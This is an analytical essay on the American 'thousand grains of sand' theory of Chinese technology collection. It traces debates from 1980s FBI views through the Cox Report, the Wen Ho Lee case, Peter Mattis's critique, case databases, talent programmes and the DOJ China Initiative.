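# The "thousand grains of sand" theory of Chinese technology collection and its use in AI research security

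## The beach story and the FBI's model of Chinese spying, 1980s to 2005

The "thousand grains of sand" theory is an American account of Chinese spying. It holds that China acquires foreign secrets and technology less through professional spies than through large numbers of students, scientists, business people and tourists who each bring home a little. American counterintelligence officers have long explained it with a story about a beach. If Russia wanted to know about the sand, it would send frogmen ashore from a submarine at night to collect a few buckets. The Americans would point satellites at the beach and produce a great deal of data. China would send a thousand tourists with orders to pick up one grain each, have them shake out their towels back home, and end up knowing more about the sand than anyone else.

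In this account the collectors are amateurs, each one takes too little to interest a prosecutor, and somebody in China puts the pieces together. Much of the later argument depends on another detail of the story, which is that somebody sent the tourists.

A case officer is a career employee of an intelligence service who recruits and directs agents, meaning people with access to secrets. Tasking is the instruction to obtain something in particular. Tradecraft is the methods spies use, such as covert communication, recruitment and secret payment. China has two main services that do this work abroad. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), which dates from 1983, resembles the CIA and the FBI combined, and its provincial departments and city bureaus can run their own operations. The other is military intelligence, which in the years this section covers was part of the Second Department of the army's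 General Staff. A Chinese physicist who chats with an American at a conference and tells his own institute what he heard works for neither service.

Peter Mattis, an analyst of Chinese intelligence who considers the story misleading, has traced its origin. According to *A Guide to Chinese Intelligence Operations* (Mattis, 2015), the FBI noticed in the 1980s that large numbers of Chinese nationals were collecting seemingly random information without much direction. The Chinese government approached many of them only after they had gone home. If that is right, the story has the order of events backwards, since its tourists receive their orders before they leave China.

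China is also not the only country that questions travellers on their return. *Gathering Intelligence Nuggets One by One* (Loeb, 1999) reports that the CIA's National Resources Division does the same with American tourists, scholars and executives. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, even brought back physical samples, like the tourists in the beach story. He visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen and took home pieces of drill core, because American specialists wanted to know what the ground was like. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts the episode from Agnew's own recollections.

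### Espionage without evidence

Paul Moore, the FBI's chief China analyst for more than twenty years until 1998, gave the theory its most careful form. In an interview for Salon's *Espionage without evidence* (1999), he described a method that used almost no tradecraft. Chinese scientists, rarely intelligence officers, get to know a foreign colleague and may wait years before asking for anything. They nearly always ask in China, at a conference or in private, often after a full day and a few drinks, a practice intelligence people call elicitation. They want what Moore called "X-plus", a little more than the visitor is entitled to tell them, and seldom a classified document. The visitor may never notice having supplied it. Moore called the result "espionage by indiscretion".

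Others in government saw much the same thing. A presidential panel under the former senator Warren Rudman wrote in June 1999 that China's services had become very proficient at "seemingly innocuous elicitations of information". *China*, by the Congressional Research Service analyst Kan (2006), reproduces this finding and describes the case that fits Moore's account best, which involved no dead drop or stolen blueprint. Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, admitted in a 1997 plea bargain that on a 1985 trip to China he had given nuclear scientists there classified information about using lasers to simulate thermonuclear explosions. His lawyer said that Lee was trying to help Chinese colleagues and improve his own standing in China.

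Nicholas Eftimiades, who wrote a 1994 book on Chinese intelligence, told Congress about similar hospitality, including the exhausting itinerary and the alcohol. But in his account, the MSS and military intelligence issued the invitations, using a university or research association as cover (Eftimiades 1998), while in Moore's the invitations came from scientists. A tired visitor at a banquet could hardly tell the difference, but it determines whether the evening was an intelligence operation.

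Moore also claimed that this kind of spying does not leave enough evidence for successful investigations and prosecutions. That is plausible as an informal remark, but it makes the theory hard to test by counting convictions, since one would expect a year without any both if Moore were right and if very little spying were going on. Testing the theory therefore requires other evidence. Defectors could describe what they were assigned to collect, if anything. Scientists can report what their hosts asked, and weapons designers can look for American features in Chinese designs. One can also check whether the cases that do come to light resemble the model.

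The figures from the period do not settle it. According to Eftimiades, about half of the nine hundred technology-transfer cases that investigators handled each year on the West Coast in the early 1990s involved the Chinese. Yet China figured in only 6 percent of the 272 significant export-control cases that the Justice Department listed for 1981 to 1992. Eftimiades put the gap down to the goods: China mostly wanted mid-level technology, which bored prosecutors. Harry Godfrey, the FBI's counterintelligence chief, explained that one person collecting one small part one time does not make a case worth taking to court. Both explanations are reasonable. So is a third, that agents opened a lot of files on people who had done nothing much. (The two figures also cover different regions and somewhat different years.)

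The exposed cases do not fit the beach story very well. When Eftimiades sorted them, the most common pattern was a recruited agent who ran a front company and used it to buy particular pieces of restricted equipment. The best-known Chinese spy of the era, Larry Chin, was a CIA translator who worked for China for some three decades, until a defector from the MSS gave the Americans the lead in 1985, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Acquiesced in China Spying, Record Shows* recounts. Moore could fairly answer that only cases that left evidence were exposed. But American officials have also told ProPublica that Chin's career was characteristic of a Chinese service with endless resources and patience, the same service that the beach story was meant to describe. The theory does not rule out much if it fits both a mole inside the CIA and a thousand tourists.

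### The Cox Report and its critics

Congress took up the model in May 1999, when a House select committee under Representative Christopher Cox published a declassified version of its findings on transfers of American technology to China. The committee's *PRC Acquisition of U.S. Technology* says, in its chapter on methods, that agents of the MSS and military intelligence account for a relatively small share of China's foreign science and technology collection, and that students, scientists, researchers and other visitors to the West gather most of it.

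Up to this point, the committee's description matches the beach story. Unlike the story, the committee also said that these people, though they sometimes act at the behest of the intelligence services, often represent research institutes, commissions and enterprises that want the information for themselves. Much of the collecting is independent of the MSS, and it often happens without central coordination. James Lilley, a former ambassador to Beijing, said that American agencies were "going nuts" searching for links to the services that were buried under layers of bureaucracy or did not exist.

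Yet in the same chapter the committee also described the MSS as relying on a network of non-professionals, outside its direct control, for the vast majority of what it seeks. The two passages are just about compatible if the MSS collects what others bring back. A hurried reader could still conclude either that the MSS runs the amateurs or that it hardly knows them. If it runs them, the response is to watch case officers and their contacts. That achieves little if the MSS hardly knows them, and the work then falls to the people who guard laboratories or grant export licences.

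The term "non-professional" also covered very different kinds of people. *The China Problem*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article that used the label "mosaic intelligence", cited the committee's story of Chinese visitors who filmed every display at an arms exhibition, gathered up the brochures and stole a cassette about a missile-defence system from an unattended booth. The committee also described Liu Chaoying, who may not have been a career spy but was a lieutenant colonel in the Chinese army and vice-president of a state aerospace firm's subsidiary. Johnny Chung, who got her into a Democratic fundraiser, said that he had received $300,000 from her and the head of Chinese military intelligence.

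The CIA and the FBI gave Congress their own version in December. In *Report to Congress on Chinese Espionage Activities Against the United States*, Tenet and Freeh (1999) wrote that the MSS and military intelligence play "only a small part" in China's science and technology collection, and that companies, institutes and defence facilities collect independently and without coordination. When an institute asks, the MSS may match its needs with an agent the service already has. They also wrote that Chinese nationals abroad gather most of this information lawfully, from libraries, the internet and unclassified databases, which newspapers rarely reported.

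That same month four scholars published a critique of the Cox Report through Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, edited by Michael May, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. In *The Cox Committee Report*, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) first objected to the committee's picture of China as a state in which a handful of Party leaders direct everything. They called this a caricature of a system whose many agencies bargain with and obstruct one another. The committee had cited a "16-Character Policy" as proof that the civilian economy exists to serve the army. The scholars read the policy as being about converting state arms factories to civilian production, and those factories made about 5 percent of China's industrial output.

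This objection weakens the inference from "a Chinese institute wanted this" to "Beijing ordered it", which the opening pages of the Cox chapter encourage. It doesn't affect the claims about amateurs, and if anything it is consistent with the committee's own remark that collection often lacks central control.

The second objection was to the committee's conclusion that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. Johnston and colleagues found no evidence for this in the public text beyond one volunteer informant with data on one system, and no way to tell what China had learned from its own work or from open publications. They cited a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which could not determine how much espionage, conferences, publications, leaks and Chinese research had each contributed. Nicholas Rostow, who had been deputy staff director of the Cox Committee,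 replied that almost all the important findings rested on classified information, which outsiders could not check. The most balanced judgement is probably the intelligence agencies' damage assessment of April 1999, which Kan summarises. It concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this had probably accelerated its programme, but the agencies could not say whether China had obtained documents or blueprints. Hecker still argues in 2026 that the belief in "grand theft" underrates Chinese scientists, who had tested a hydrogen bomb by 1967.

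### Wen Ho Lee

While the committees argued, the FBI had a suspect in the leak of design information on the W88, the most advanced American miniature warhead. The CIA had obtained a Chinese document containing the information in 1995, and investigators looked for the source at Los Alamos. Kan reports that Notra Trulock, who led the Energy Department's inquiry, said he listed 70 people at the laboratory who had visited China, cut the list to 12 and gave it to the FBI. The FBI eliminated everyone except Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American scientist whose wife, Sylvia, had herself informed the FBI about Chinese visitors from 1985 to 1991. Robert Vrooman, the former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, objected that a detailed description of the W88 had gone to 548 recipients across the government, the military and defence companies. The investigators' decision to start with scientists who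 had visited China makes sense if they already believed that China gets its secrets through such visits.

Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. In December 1999 they indicted him on 59 felony counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information because he had copied files from the laboratory's computers onto tapes, and a judge denied him bail. Public disclosures then weakened the case. The government had raised the files' classification after Lee copied them, a senior weapons expert testified that 99 percent of the material was publicly available, and an FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony about Lee's supposed deceptions. On September 13, 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count and was sentenced to the 278 days he had already served. Judge James Parker apologised to him for the unfair way he had been detained. Lee said the tapes were backups and he had thrown them away. FBI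 agents dug through a landfill but reportedly could not find them.

Moore was the FBI's best-known proponent of the grains-of-sand model, and a year earlier he had doubted the case, the most famous prosecution of the period, because it did not fit the model. He told Salon that Chinese handlers would not ask a scientist to download classified files, since the risk was too great and they wanted "what's between their ears".

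Vrooman and Charles Washington, a former acting head of counterintelligence at the Energy Department, said that investigators had singled Lee out because of his ethnicity. Vrooman added that they had ignored Caucasian scientists with similar backgrounds. Trulock denied that race was ever a factor. Harry Brandon, a former head of FBI counterintelligence, responded in Salon that the bureau was targeting Chinese-Americans "because they are targets" of Beijing, and that if anyone was racially biased, it was the Chinese service. Moore agreed that China targeted Chinese-Americans, but he thought it did so because they were easier to meet, not because they were more willing to spy.

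Brandon also estimated that "probably 99.99 percent" of Chinese-Americans would refuse such approaches. If that is roughly right, ancestry may help predict whom China approaches, but it is almost no help in identifying who leaked warhead secrets. Lilley made a similar point in 2000, writing that Chinese recruiting efforts did not make Chinese-Americans suspect as a group.

The official reviews mostly cleared the investigators of racism. In a letter that Kan quotes, Senators Fred Thompson and Joseph Lieberman saw no basis for the claim that the inquiry had begun with the Lees' race. They wrote that investigators considered ethnicity later, because FBI experts said that Beijing tries to recruit Chinese-American scientists. Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor who reviewed the case for the Attorney General, reached a similar conclusion about race but also found that the Lees should never have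 been the only suspects. Even by the senators' account, the FBI's model of Chinese spying gave investigators a reason to count a suspect's Chinese ancestry against him.

### The newspaper version

None of this did the model much harm in the press. In May 2005 the New York Post ran a column by Peter Brookes, which the Heritage Foundation also published as *Legion of Amateurs* (2005). Brookes compared Chinese collection to building a beach one grain at a time. He left out the independent institutes described in the Cox Report. Instead, he wrote that the MSS "often co-opts" travellers and that the 150,000 Chinese students and researchers in the United States, though not all spies, gave it a large pool of potential recruits. Two months later the military-affairs site StrategyPage (2005) said China's system is called "a thousand grains of sand", presenting an American joke as Chinese doctrine.

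That October the FBI arrested Chi Mak, a naturalised citizen who worked on submarine propulsion for a California defence firm, along with his wife and his brother. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spy case patterns the Chinese style of espionage* presented the arrests as an example of a network of "relative amateurs" who each produce a small bit of data. It drew on the Intelligence Threat Handbook, a government manual for security officers, which put the share of MSS recruitment efforts aimed at Chinese-Americans at 98 percent. If those efforts were as invisible as Moore maintained, it is hard to see how anyone could have counted them.

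The FBI also said it had recovered two torn-up lists in Chinese from Mak's rubbish. One urged him to attend more seminars and named technologies of interest, including torpedoes and aircraft-carrier electronics. Moore told The Christian Science Monitor that the lists would be evidence of more direct control than is typical for Chinese agents. He said the man on the American side was usually "just making it up as he goes along".

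## Peter Mattis and the case against the model, 2012 to 2019

Moore considered the Chi Mak case unusual because somebody seemed to be giving instructions. Seven years later Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst, used Mak as an example of normal Chinese practice. In *Beyond Spy vs. Spy*, an article for the CIA's journal Studies in Intelligence, Mattis (2012) grouped Mak with three others whose cases revolved around a single Chinese intelligence officer, or possibly two. He wrote that all four took money for sensitive information and knew they were in an intelligence relationship. Mattis was by then editing a newsletter on China for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute where he later became a fellow.

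Mattis's article reduced the grains-of-sand model to four tenets: Chinese intelligence concentrates on ethnic Chinese as sources, relies more on amateur collectors than on professional officers, does not use the tradecraft familiar to Western services, and seeks large volumes of low-grade or unclassified information. He thought observers had formed this view by treating all of China's acquisition of foreign technology, legal and illegal, as intelligence work.

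Some Western writers had traced the model to the Chinese language. I.C. Smith, a former FBI agent, and the historian Nigel West wrote that Chinese has no real distinction between "intelligence" and "information", which would explain why collectors pick up whatever they find. Mattis replied with Chinese definitions, chiefly that of Qian Xuesen, the American-trained scientist who founded China's rocket programme. Qian defined intelligence as knowledge needed to solve a specific problem, so it has to be timely and relevant and cannot be random. Chinese military textbooks define it in much the same way.

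That answers the argument from vocabulary, but it is weaker evidence about practice, since a service can define intelligence strictly and still collect a lot of useless material. Qian also helped set up China's system for gathering foreign scientific literature, and his definition applies to a librarian who orders the right journal as well as to a spy. The definition is evidence against random collection, but it doesn't show whether the collectors are amateurs.

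Mattis was blunter in *China's Intelligence Services and Espionage Operations* (2016), the transcript of a hearing held by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He called the model "simply wrong" and said it had never been right. Peter Brookes, who had written the "Legion of Amateurs" column eleven years earlier, co-chaired the hearing.

### Three agents and their handlers

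The evidence was in his written testimony. Mattis (2016), in *Chinese Human Intelligence Operations against the United States*, described three operations in some detail.

Chinese intelligence recruited Larry Wu-Tai Chin, the mole exposed in 1985, while he was working for the American mission in Nanjing before 1949. By Mattis's count, he reported to China for almost forty years. He translated for the US Army in Korea, where he helped to interrogate prisoners, and later for the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign media for the CIA. China may have paid him more than $1 million. To signal that he had documents to deliver, Chin posted a letter to an accommodation address in Hong Kong, a harmless-looking address that an intelligence service uses to receive mail. He then met a courier in Canada at a prearranged time and handed over the documents. He also travelled secretly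 to China to meet his handlers and receive recognition for his work. His case contradicts the tenet that China does not use such standard tradecraft.

Chinese military intelligence recruited Kuo Tai-Shen, who sold furniture in Louisiana, in the 1990s on one of his frequent business trips to the mainland. He had no access to American government information, but he had married into Taiwanese political circles, and his handlers encouraged him to make friends in the Defense Department. He made two, James Fondren and Gregg Bergersen. Fondren, a retired officer, worked as a consultant with Kuo as his main client and wrote him assessments of American policy, then took a job in the Washington office of the US Pacific Command. Bergersen worked for the agency that handles arms sales to foreign governments. He gave Kuo classified information about sales to Taiwan, believing that Kuo worked for Taipei,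 and Kuo held out the prospect of starting an arms-export business together after Bergersen retired. So Bergersen knew that he was in an intelligence relationship, as Mattis had written in 2012, but was wrong about which country he was helping.

Kuo's handlers met him only in China, gave him a courier and tried to teach him to use email discreetly. The case is evidence against two of the model's tenets, because professional officers were handling the salesman and they wanted high-grade information on a particular subject.

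Glenn Duffie Shriver, a recent American graduate living in China, entered an essay contest on US-China relations that Chinese intelligence used to find young people who might be useful later. A young case officer and one or two colleagues met him several times, and their service, probably the MSS, paid him $70,000 to apply for US government jobs. He failed the State Department's entrance exam twice, and the authorities arrested him in the summer of 2010 while he was trying to join the CIA. Shriver was not ethnically Chinese, which contradicts the model's tenet about sources. His case is also hard to reconcile with mass collection, because his handlers were paying for access he did not yet have. The case is weaker evidence against the model on tradecraft, since Shriver communicated by ordinary email and had no special equipment.

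Three cases are enough to refute the claim that China never pays its agents or never approaches outsiders, but not to establish what it does most of the time. Mattis told the commission that he kept a database of 60 or 70 cases, which is a better basis. But his 2012 article rested its empirical argument on cases linked to the intelligence services and set aside other illegal activity by Chinese nationals and companies. Cases chosen that way will nearly always involve an intelligence officer. All three operations were also aimed at government secrets, while Moore and the Cox Report had mostly discussed science and technology. The two services play only a small part in that area, as Tenet and Freeh had told Congress in 1999.

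### Why professionals can look like amateurs

Mattis offered an explanation of how experienced FBI officers could come to believe that China relied on large numbers of amateurs. In his account, Chinese case officers mostly stay in China, where they recruit people visiting on business or to study, then send them home to find sources of their own. American investigators see this go-between, called a principal agent, who has little training and improvises. "It can look amateurish because it is," Mattis wrote. The agent's relationship with his professional case officer is out of sight in China, and investigators may learn of it only if he talks after his arrest.

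Until 2008, according to the 2012 article, every exposed Chinese operation had involved some activity inside China. At the 2016 hearing, Mattis said he knew of only two exceptions. In one, China recruited Lo Hsien-che, a Taiwanese general, while he was stationed in Bangkok, and his main handler posed as a businesswoman in Thailand. In the other, Baibur Maihesuti, a Uighur in Sweden, informed on other Uighurs for two officers, one under cover as a journalist and the other as a diplomat.

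Mattis did not rate Chinese spies highly. He wrote that the purges of the Mao years removed or killed many of the officers who knew how to handle foreign agents. The MSS seems to have no central training that would guarantee a minimum of competence in its provincial departments. Mattis told the commission that nobody could point to a single Chinese use of a dead drop, a hiding place where spies leave things for one another. He thought the danger came more from the scale of the effort and what it might achieve than from skill. His disagreement with the model over tradecraft is therefore narrower than "simply wrong" suggests.

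Moore and Mattis may also disagree less about patience than it seems. The hosts Moore described waited years before asking for anything, whereas people Mattis interviewed described offers of money within one to three meetings. But Mattis said this haste had developed over the previous fifteen years, so Moore could have been right about the 1980s.

Mattis thought this reliance on a home base also explained why so many known agents are ethnic Chinese. An officer who has seen little of the world and works from an office in China will do best with people who visit often and whose manners he understands. Many of the services' targets are also Chinese, such as Taiwan's government and dissidents overseas. Mattis concluded that the pattern owes more to opportunity than to intent. Moore had similarly argued that Chinese-Americans were simply easier to meet. If Mattis is right, the pattern should weaken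 once officers work abroad. The two cases from outside China don't test this, because the targets were a Taiwanese and a Uighur.

In 2019 Mattis published *Chinese Communist Espionage* with Matthew Brazil, a former army officer and diplomat. Axios' *New book unveils China's formidable spy agencies* credits Mattis with a leading part in debunking the "thousand grains of sand" theory, which it links to racial profiling. Brazil told Axios that China also recruits people with no Chinese heritage, so profiling would not stop its espionage.

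### Services, institutes and entrepreneurs

Mattis's main complaint in 2012 was that the model gives a counterintelligence service no way to rank the possible targets of its surveillance. He wrote that the term "Chinese intelligence" becomes almost meaningless if it covers the MSS, a telecoms company and a crook with a stolen blueprint. These collectors differ in their motives, the traces they leave and the damage they can do. Investigators who expect amateurs may neglect the professionals, and an office that treats every trade secret theft as intelligence work has less time to study what the intelligence services are doing. The model also leads investigators to focus on the individual suspect when they should focus on the organisation behind him. In 2016 Mattis told the commission that even a little progress on one of these threats takes a great deal of investigative work, which often does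 not produce a case.

Mattis conceded in his testimony that the intelligence services do not run most of China's effort to acquire foreign science and technology. His 2015 guide described many of the collectors as scientists and engineers, "intelligence amateurs, but subject matter experts", who know exactly what they want and why. They often target single components, which are less protected than complete systems, because they are trying to solve one problem in a larger project of their own.

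Much of the work is legal. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC) runs what Mattis called a national library system. Its staff collect and catalogue foreign publications, and a Chinese researcher starting a project can ask them for relevant papers and a briefing on the state of the field. Some people inside the system estimate that foreign information cuts research costs by 40 to 50 percent and research time by 60 to 70 percent. These figures are probably generous, since they come from the system itself. Even half those savings would be large, and they would not depend on spies or tourists gathering information.

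Mattis also described theft for profit. He wrote that Beijing has in effect created market incentives for economic espionage in strategic industries, and that many Chinese nationals see state support as a way to get ahead. His example was Jin Hanjuan, a Motorola employee whom officers stopped at the airport as she tried to leave the United States with company secrets worth several hundred million dollars. She meant either to start a business or to improve her standing at a Chinese telecoms firm, which also did business with the army.

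Together, the criticism and the concessions leave three accounts of who is behind a given act of collection. In the first, an intelligence service directs it, and one would expect to find an officer, a specific request, payment and some attempt at concealment, as with Kuo. In the second, another state body or a company directs it because it wants the technology for itself, and the evidence would be a purchase order, a contract or an engineer's list of requirements. In the third, nobody directs it. A person takes something hoping for a reward that the state has made likely, and looks for a buyer, investor or job afterwards. Jin's case seems to fit this third account.

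A company that wants a contract has reason enough to obtain a rival's bid without an order from Beijing. A Danish case illustrates this kind of company-directed collection. Cooper (2025) reports in *Inside The Massive PRC Intelligence Machine Working On US Soil* that in 2019 the telecoms operator TDC was comparing bids from Huawei and Ericsson for its 5G network. Investigators found evidence that an engineer who was not authorised to see the bids had opened Ericsson's final offer before a meeting with Huawei staff. Huawei submitted a revised bid within hours of that meeting.

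The order of events is often the best clue to whether the state directed a theft. A request made beforehand suggests that it did, while a search for buyers afterwards suggests private gain. The collector's employer is a less reliable guide, because people who work for the state may also steal for private gain. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found signs that some Chinese army units had stolen commercial technology and passed it to private companies for cash or favours.

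### A transfer system in plain sight

William Hannas, James Mulvenon and Anna Puglisi, who all read Chinese and worked largely from Chinese documents, came to a view of China's intelligence services similar to Mattis's, but a much darker view of its technology collection as a whole. In their book *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013), they reject the thousand grains of sand as one of several "urban myths". Their list of myths overlaps with Mattis's tenets and adds two: that China prefers to coax secrets out of people instead of paying for them, and that it avoids people with flawed characters. They also go further than Mattis on ethnicity, arguing that China wants many more non-Chinese agents but has failed to recruit them.

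The book is mainly about a state project to avoid the cost of research by using other countries' results. Arturo Munoz's 2015 review, also titled *Chinese Industrial Espionage*, lists the project's parts: foreign companies' laboratories in China, national technology-transfer centres, advocacy groups in the United States that find new technology and match it with Chinese customers, and a state agency's database of foreign experts. About 440,000 such experts work in China each year. An exchange centre in McLean, Virginia, keeps records of Chinese scholars in America to match their skills to the needs of Chinese industries. Hardly any of this is secret, and Munoz remarks that the book's title is misleading because much of the book is not about espionage.

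A state can direct collection without necessarily telling any one person what to take. If it publishes the technologies it wants, pays for their transfer and maintains offices to receive them, it has organised collection on a vast scale. This account rejects the beach story but describes a larger effort, in which collectors choose for themselves what to take.

Munoz, writing in the CIA's journal, thought they had overcorrected. He objected that, in their eagerness to discredit myths, they play down the non-traditional techniques China adds to standard tradecraft. He relied on David Wise's *Tiger Trap* (2011), where senior FBI counterintelligence officers repeat the bureau's account of co-opted travellers and of visitors whose hosts coax secrets out of them. Wise thought these methods helped explain why Chinese case officers are rarely caught.

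The objection is fair in that Kuo's case doesn't rule out the collection at banquets that Moore described. But the rarity of arrests is poor evidence for such collection. Mattis's explanation also predicts few arrests, because officers who never leave China are rarely caught. In addition, Wise's informants came from the bureau whose model was in dispute.

Munoz quotes better evidence from a 1991 Chinese manual on collecting defence technology. The manual advises readers to pick through public materials and accumulate information "a drop at a time" until the outline of a secret appears. This suggests that at least some people in China believed in the mosaic approach, but they expected trained information specialists to do the work by reading American publications.

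### Counting the cases

Nicholas Eftimiades has done the most to replace anecdotes with numbers. In a press briefing, recorded in the New York Foreign Press Center's *Implications of Chinese Intellectual Property Violations on Developing Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2019), he described a database of about 475 cases, which includes illegal exports and thefts of trade secrets as well as spying in the strict sense. He called the pattern a "whole-of-society approach", in which state-owned firms, private companies, universities and individuals all collect alongside the intelligence services.

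Eftimiades's findings only partly fit the grains-of-sand model. Tradecraft ranged from excellent to "amateur hour" even within the MSS, and he doubted that anyone was coordinating the whole effort. People stole for business deals, cash or academic posts. He was surprised that the average age in the economic espionage cases was in the fifties. He nicknamed this pattern the "retirement program" because people nearing the end of an American career took research back to China to secure a position. Most of what he found resembles the account of theft for private gain more than the model's image of students each collecting a little information.

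He also told the journalists that there were 363,000 Chinese students and scholars in the United States, and that if 1 percent of them were "bad", that would make 3,600 active cases. The 1 percent was his guess at the share of bad people in any population, so the result does not measure anything specific to China.

By the following year the database had grown to 595 cases. Eftimiades (2020), in *The 5 Faces Of Chinese Espionage*, reported that employees of state-owned enterprises had committed about 23 percent of the espionage. In 435 cases, or 73 percent, the target was a technology that appears in Chinese policy documents such as the Made in China 2025 industrial plan. He saw this as a close match between China's public and covert aims. The match is real, but it does not help decide between the three accounts, because an MSS officer, a state aerospace firm and an engineer hoping for a grant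 would all consult the same plan. The plans also cover most fields of advanced technology, and we can't tell how far 73 percent exceeds chance without knowing how much of the technology worth stealing falls outside them.

Eftimiades put more weight on Chinese law, which since 2017 has required every organisation and citizen to support national intelligence work. "There is no option," he told the journalists. The law makes it risky to assume that a Chinese company could refuse a request, but each case still needs evidence that someone made one.

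Eftimiades's more recent figures attribute a larger share of cases to the professionals. In a briefing that Cooper reported in February 2025, covering 855 cases, the MSS accounted for half and the army for almost 30 percent. State firms, universities, front companies and non-traditional collectors shared the rest. If these groups account for only a fifth, the known cases look very unlike what the "thousand grains of sand" theory describes. However, in 2019 Eftimiades sorted cases by the end customer. If he still does, a smuggling case counts as an army case when the goods reached the army, even if no officer ever spoke to the smuggler.

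The briefing also showed that intelligence officers based in China no longer need a source to travel there. Chinese intelligence recruited US Navy sailor Jinchao Wei online and another Navy sailor, Wenheng Zhao, through an investment group on the messaging service WeChat.

Eftimiades's current view combines the two pictures. Small Wars Journal's *Understanding Chinese Espionage Through 900 Cases* (2025) summarises an interview that describes an increasingly sophisticated MSS working within a whole-of-society effort. The notes to a later podcast, Cherington's *Inside China's Espionage Enterprise*, describe a system that "incentivizes espionage behavior", which is close to what Mattis wrote about market incentives in 2015. In July 2026 Eftimiades warned of an increase in economic espionage, according to the Atlantic Council's *Eftimiades interviewed on China Insider Podcast on Chinese intelligence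 operations* (2026).

Other counts differ, largely because of what they exclude. CSIS's *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022) lists 152 publicly reported cases. Where the actor and intent were known, 45 percent of the actors worked for the Chinese military or government and 30 percent were private citizens. But the survey excludes 50 attempts to smuggle arms or controlled technology and more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits by American companies, where companies and lone entrepreneurs would be likely to appear. A later version lists 224 incidents, 69 percent of them reported after Xi Jinping took office. That rise could reflect more spying, more investigation or more publicity.

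All these lists contain only cases that somebody discovered. Mattis warned that the known cases are a small share of the total and may not include the most sophisticated operations. Eftimiades did not know whether his 595 cases were 90 percent of the total or 10 percent. The gaps also bias the lists in more than one way. Amateurs may be overrepresented, because an engineer with a suitcase full of company documents is easy to catch. But the lists can also miss Moore's indiscreet dinner guests, who leave no evidence, and careful officers in Beijing, whom investigators can't reach.

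Prosecutors' decisions about whom to charge also limit the record. Helen Xiaoming Gao, a contract translator for the State Department, admitted taking money from people she believed to be Chinese intelligence officers in return for reports on American government employees. As Mattis told the commission, the Justice Department declined to charge her, and the reason is not clear from the court papers.

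## Talent programmes, prosecutions and university research, 2008 to 2026

A talent programme is a state scheme that offers money or posts to experts abroad who bring their knowledge to China. The best known is the Thousand Talents Plan, which the Chinese Communist Party created in 2008, partly because so many of the country's best researchers had left for North America and Britain. It aimed to recruit 1,000 leading scientists and other specialists within five to ten years. American officials became uneasy after 2010, when the plan added a part-time track for Chinese scientists who kept their posts abroad, as Rowe recounts in *Academic Economic Espionage?* (2023). A scientist with a laboratory in each country could keep taking knowledge to China for as long as the arrangement lasted.

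The offers could be generous. *Two years of the DOJ's China Initiative* (2021), published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, quotes the phrase "lucrative compensation packages, prestigious titles, and custom-built laboratories" from a Trump administration report. Prosecutors said Wuhan University of Technology had promised Charles Lieber, the chair of Harvard's chemistry department, up to $50,000 a month, plus living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. In return, he was to train the university's young staff and doctoral students, and publish and apply for patents in its name.

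The same government report conceded that none of that is necessarily illegal. A professor may take a paid post in China if her employer and funders know about it and allow it. She breaks the law if she hides the post from an agency that asks about it in a grant application, or doesn't pay tax on the income. Federal employees have less freedom, since the law forbids them to accept outside pay for their government work. The Hoover Institution's *Technology and Research* reported that the plan's official websites listed more than 300 American government researchers and more than 600 company employees who had taken its money, many without telling their employers.

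Other applicants stole secrets. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the think tank ITIF, describes Yu Long, an engineer at an American aerospace research centre. The plan accepted him after he expressed interest in 2013, and the Chinese side asked him for documents from his work to support the claims in his application. Agents arrested him in November 2014 after he tried to fly to China with papers on the engines of the F-22 and F-35 fighters. Xiaorong You, a chemist at Coca-Cola, agreed to give a Chinese company the secrets of food-packaging coatings that had cost about $120 million to develop. In return, the company would employ her, and her partner there would help her win a Thousand Talents award. A jury convicted her of economic espionage in 2021.

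American officials see such cases as the grains-of-sand model with paid collectors. The Hoover Institution called the plan China's "most systematic channel" for finding non-traditional collectors abroad, and argued that these collectors do not act on their own. It described exchanges in which visitors to China learn what interests their hosts, go home to America to collect more, and then return to China.

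But the plan fits the critics' account at least as well. It was a public Party scheme and did not need a spy service to recruit the scientists or piece together what they brought. It also sought leading people in their fields. A professor who opens a second laboratory in Wuhan brings much more than a small piece of information, and he knows what it is for. The Hoover Institution's evidence shows organisation, mostly by the technology-transfer offices that Hannas and his co-authors had described in 2013.

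As American scrutiny of the scheme grew, the Chinese authorities removed participants' names from the internet, told universities to stop mentioning it and renamed it the National High-End Foreign Experts Recruitment Plan. According to ITIF, the new application guide calls for senior technical and managerial staff from well-known companies as well as academic institutions. The secrecy makes it harder for an American employer to tell a lawful second job from a concealed one, but it doesn't mean that the recruiters are spies.

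### The China Initiative

In November 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme to find and prosecute Chinese theft of trade secrets. He said Chinese espionage now reached research laboratories and universities as well as defence agencies. One of the initiative's written goals was to develop an enforcement strategy for non-traditional collectors, including university researchers whom China was co-opting to transfer technology. FBI director Christopher Wray complained that through the talent programmes American taxpayers were paying for China's technological development.

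The department also wanted a large number of cases. John Demers, who led the initiative, hoped that all 94 US Attorney's Offices would bring cases under it. Andrew Lelling, the US Attorney in Boston, predicted that prosecutions would peak and then fall as universities became more alert to the problem.

The department never clearly defined what made a case part of the initiative, so the best counts come from outsiders. Guo, Aloe and Hao of MIT Technology Review found 77 cases against about 150 people by December 2021. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants by then, with many cases still open. Nineteen cases, or 25 percent, included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. That law also covers ordinary trade-secret theft, so prosecutors alleged theft for a foreign government in an even smaller share of cases. Another 23 cases, or 30 percent, concerned research integrity, which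 usually meant a researcher had not disclosed a Chinese post or Chinese money. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

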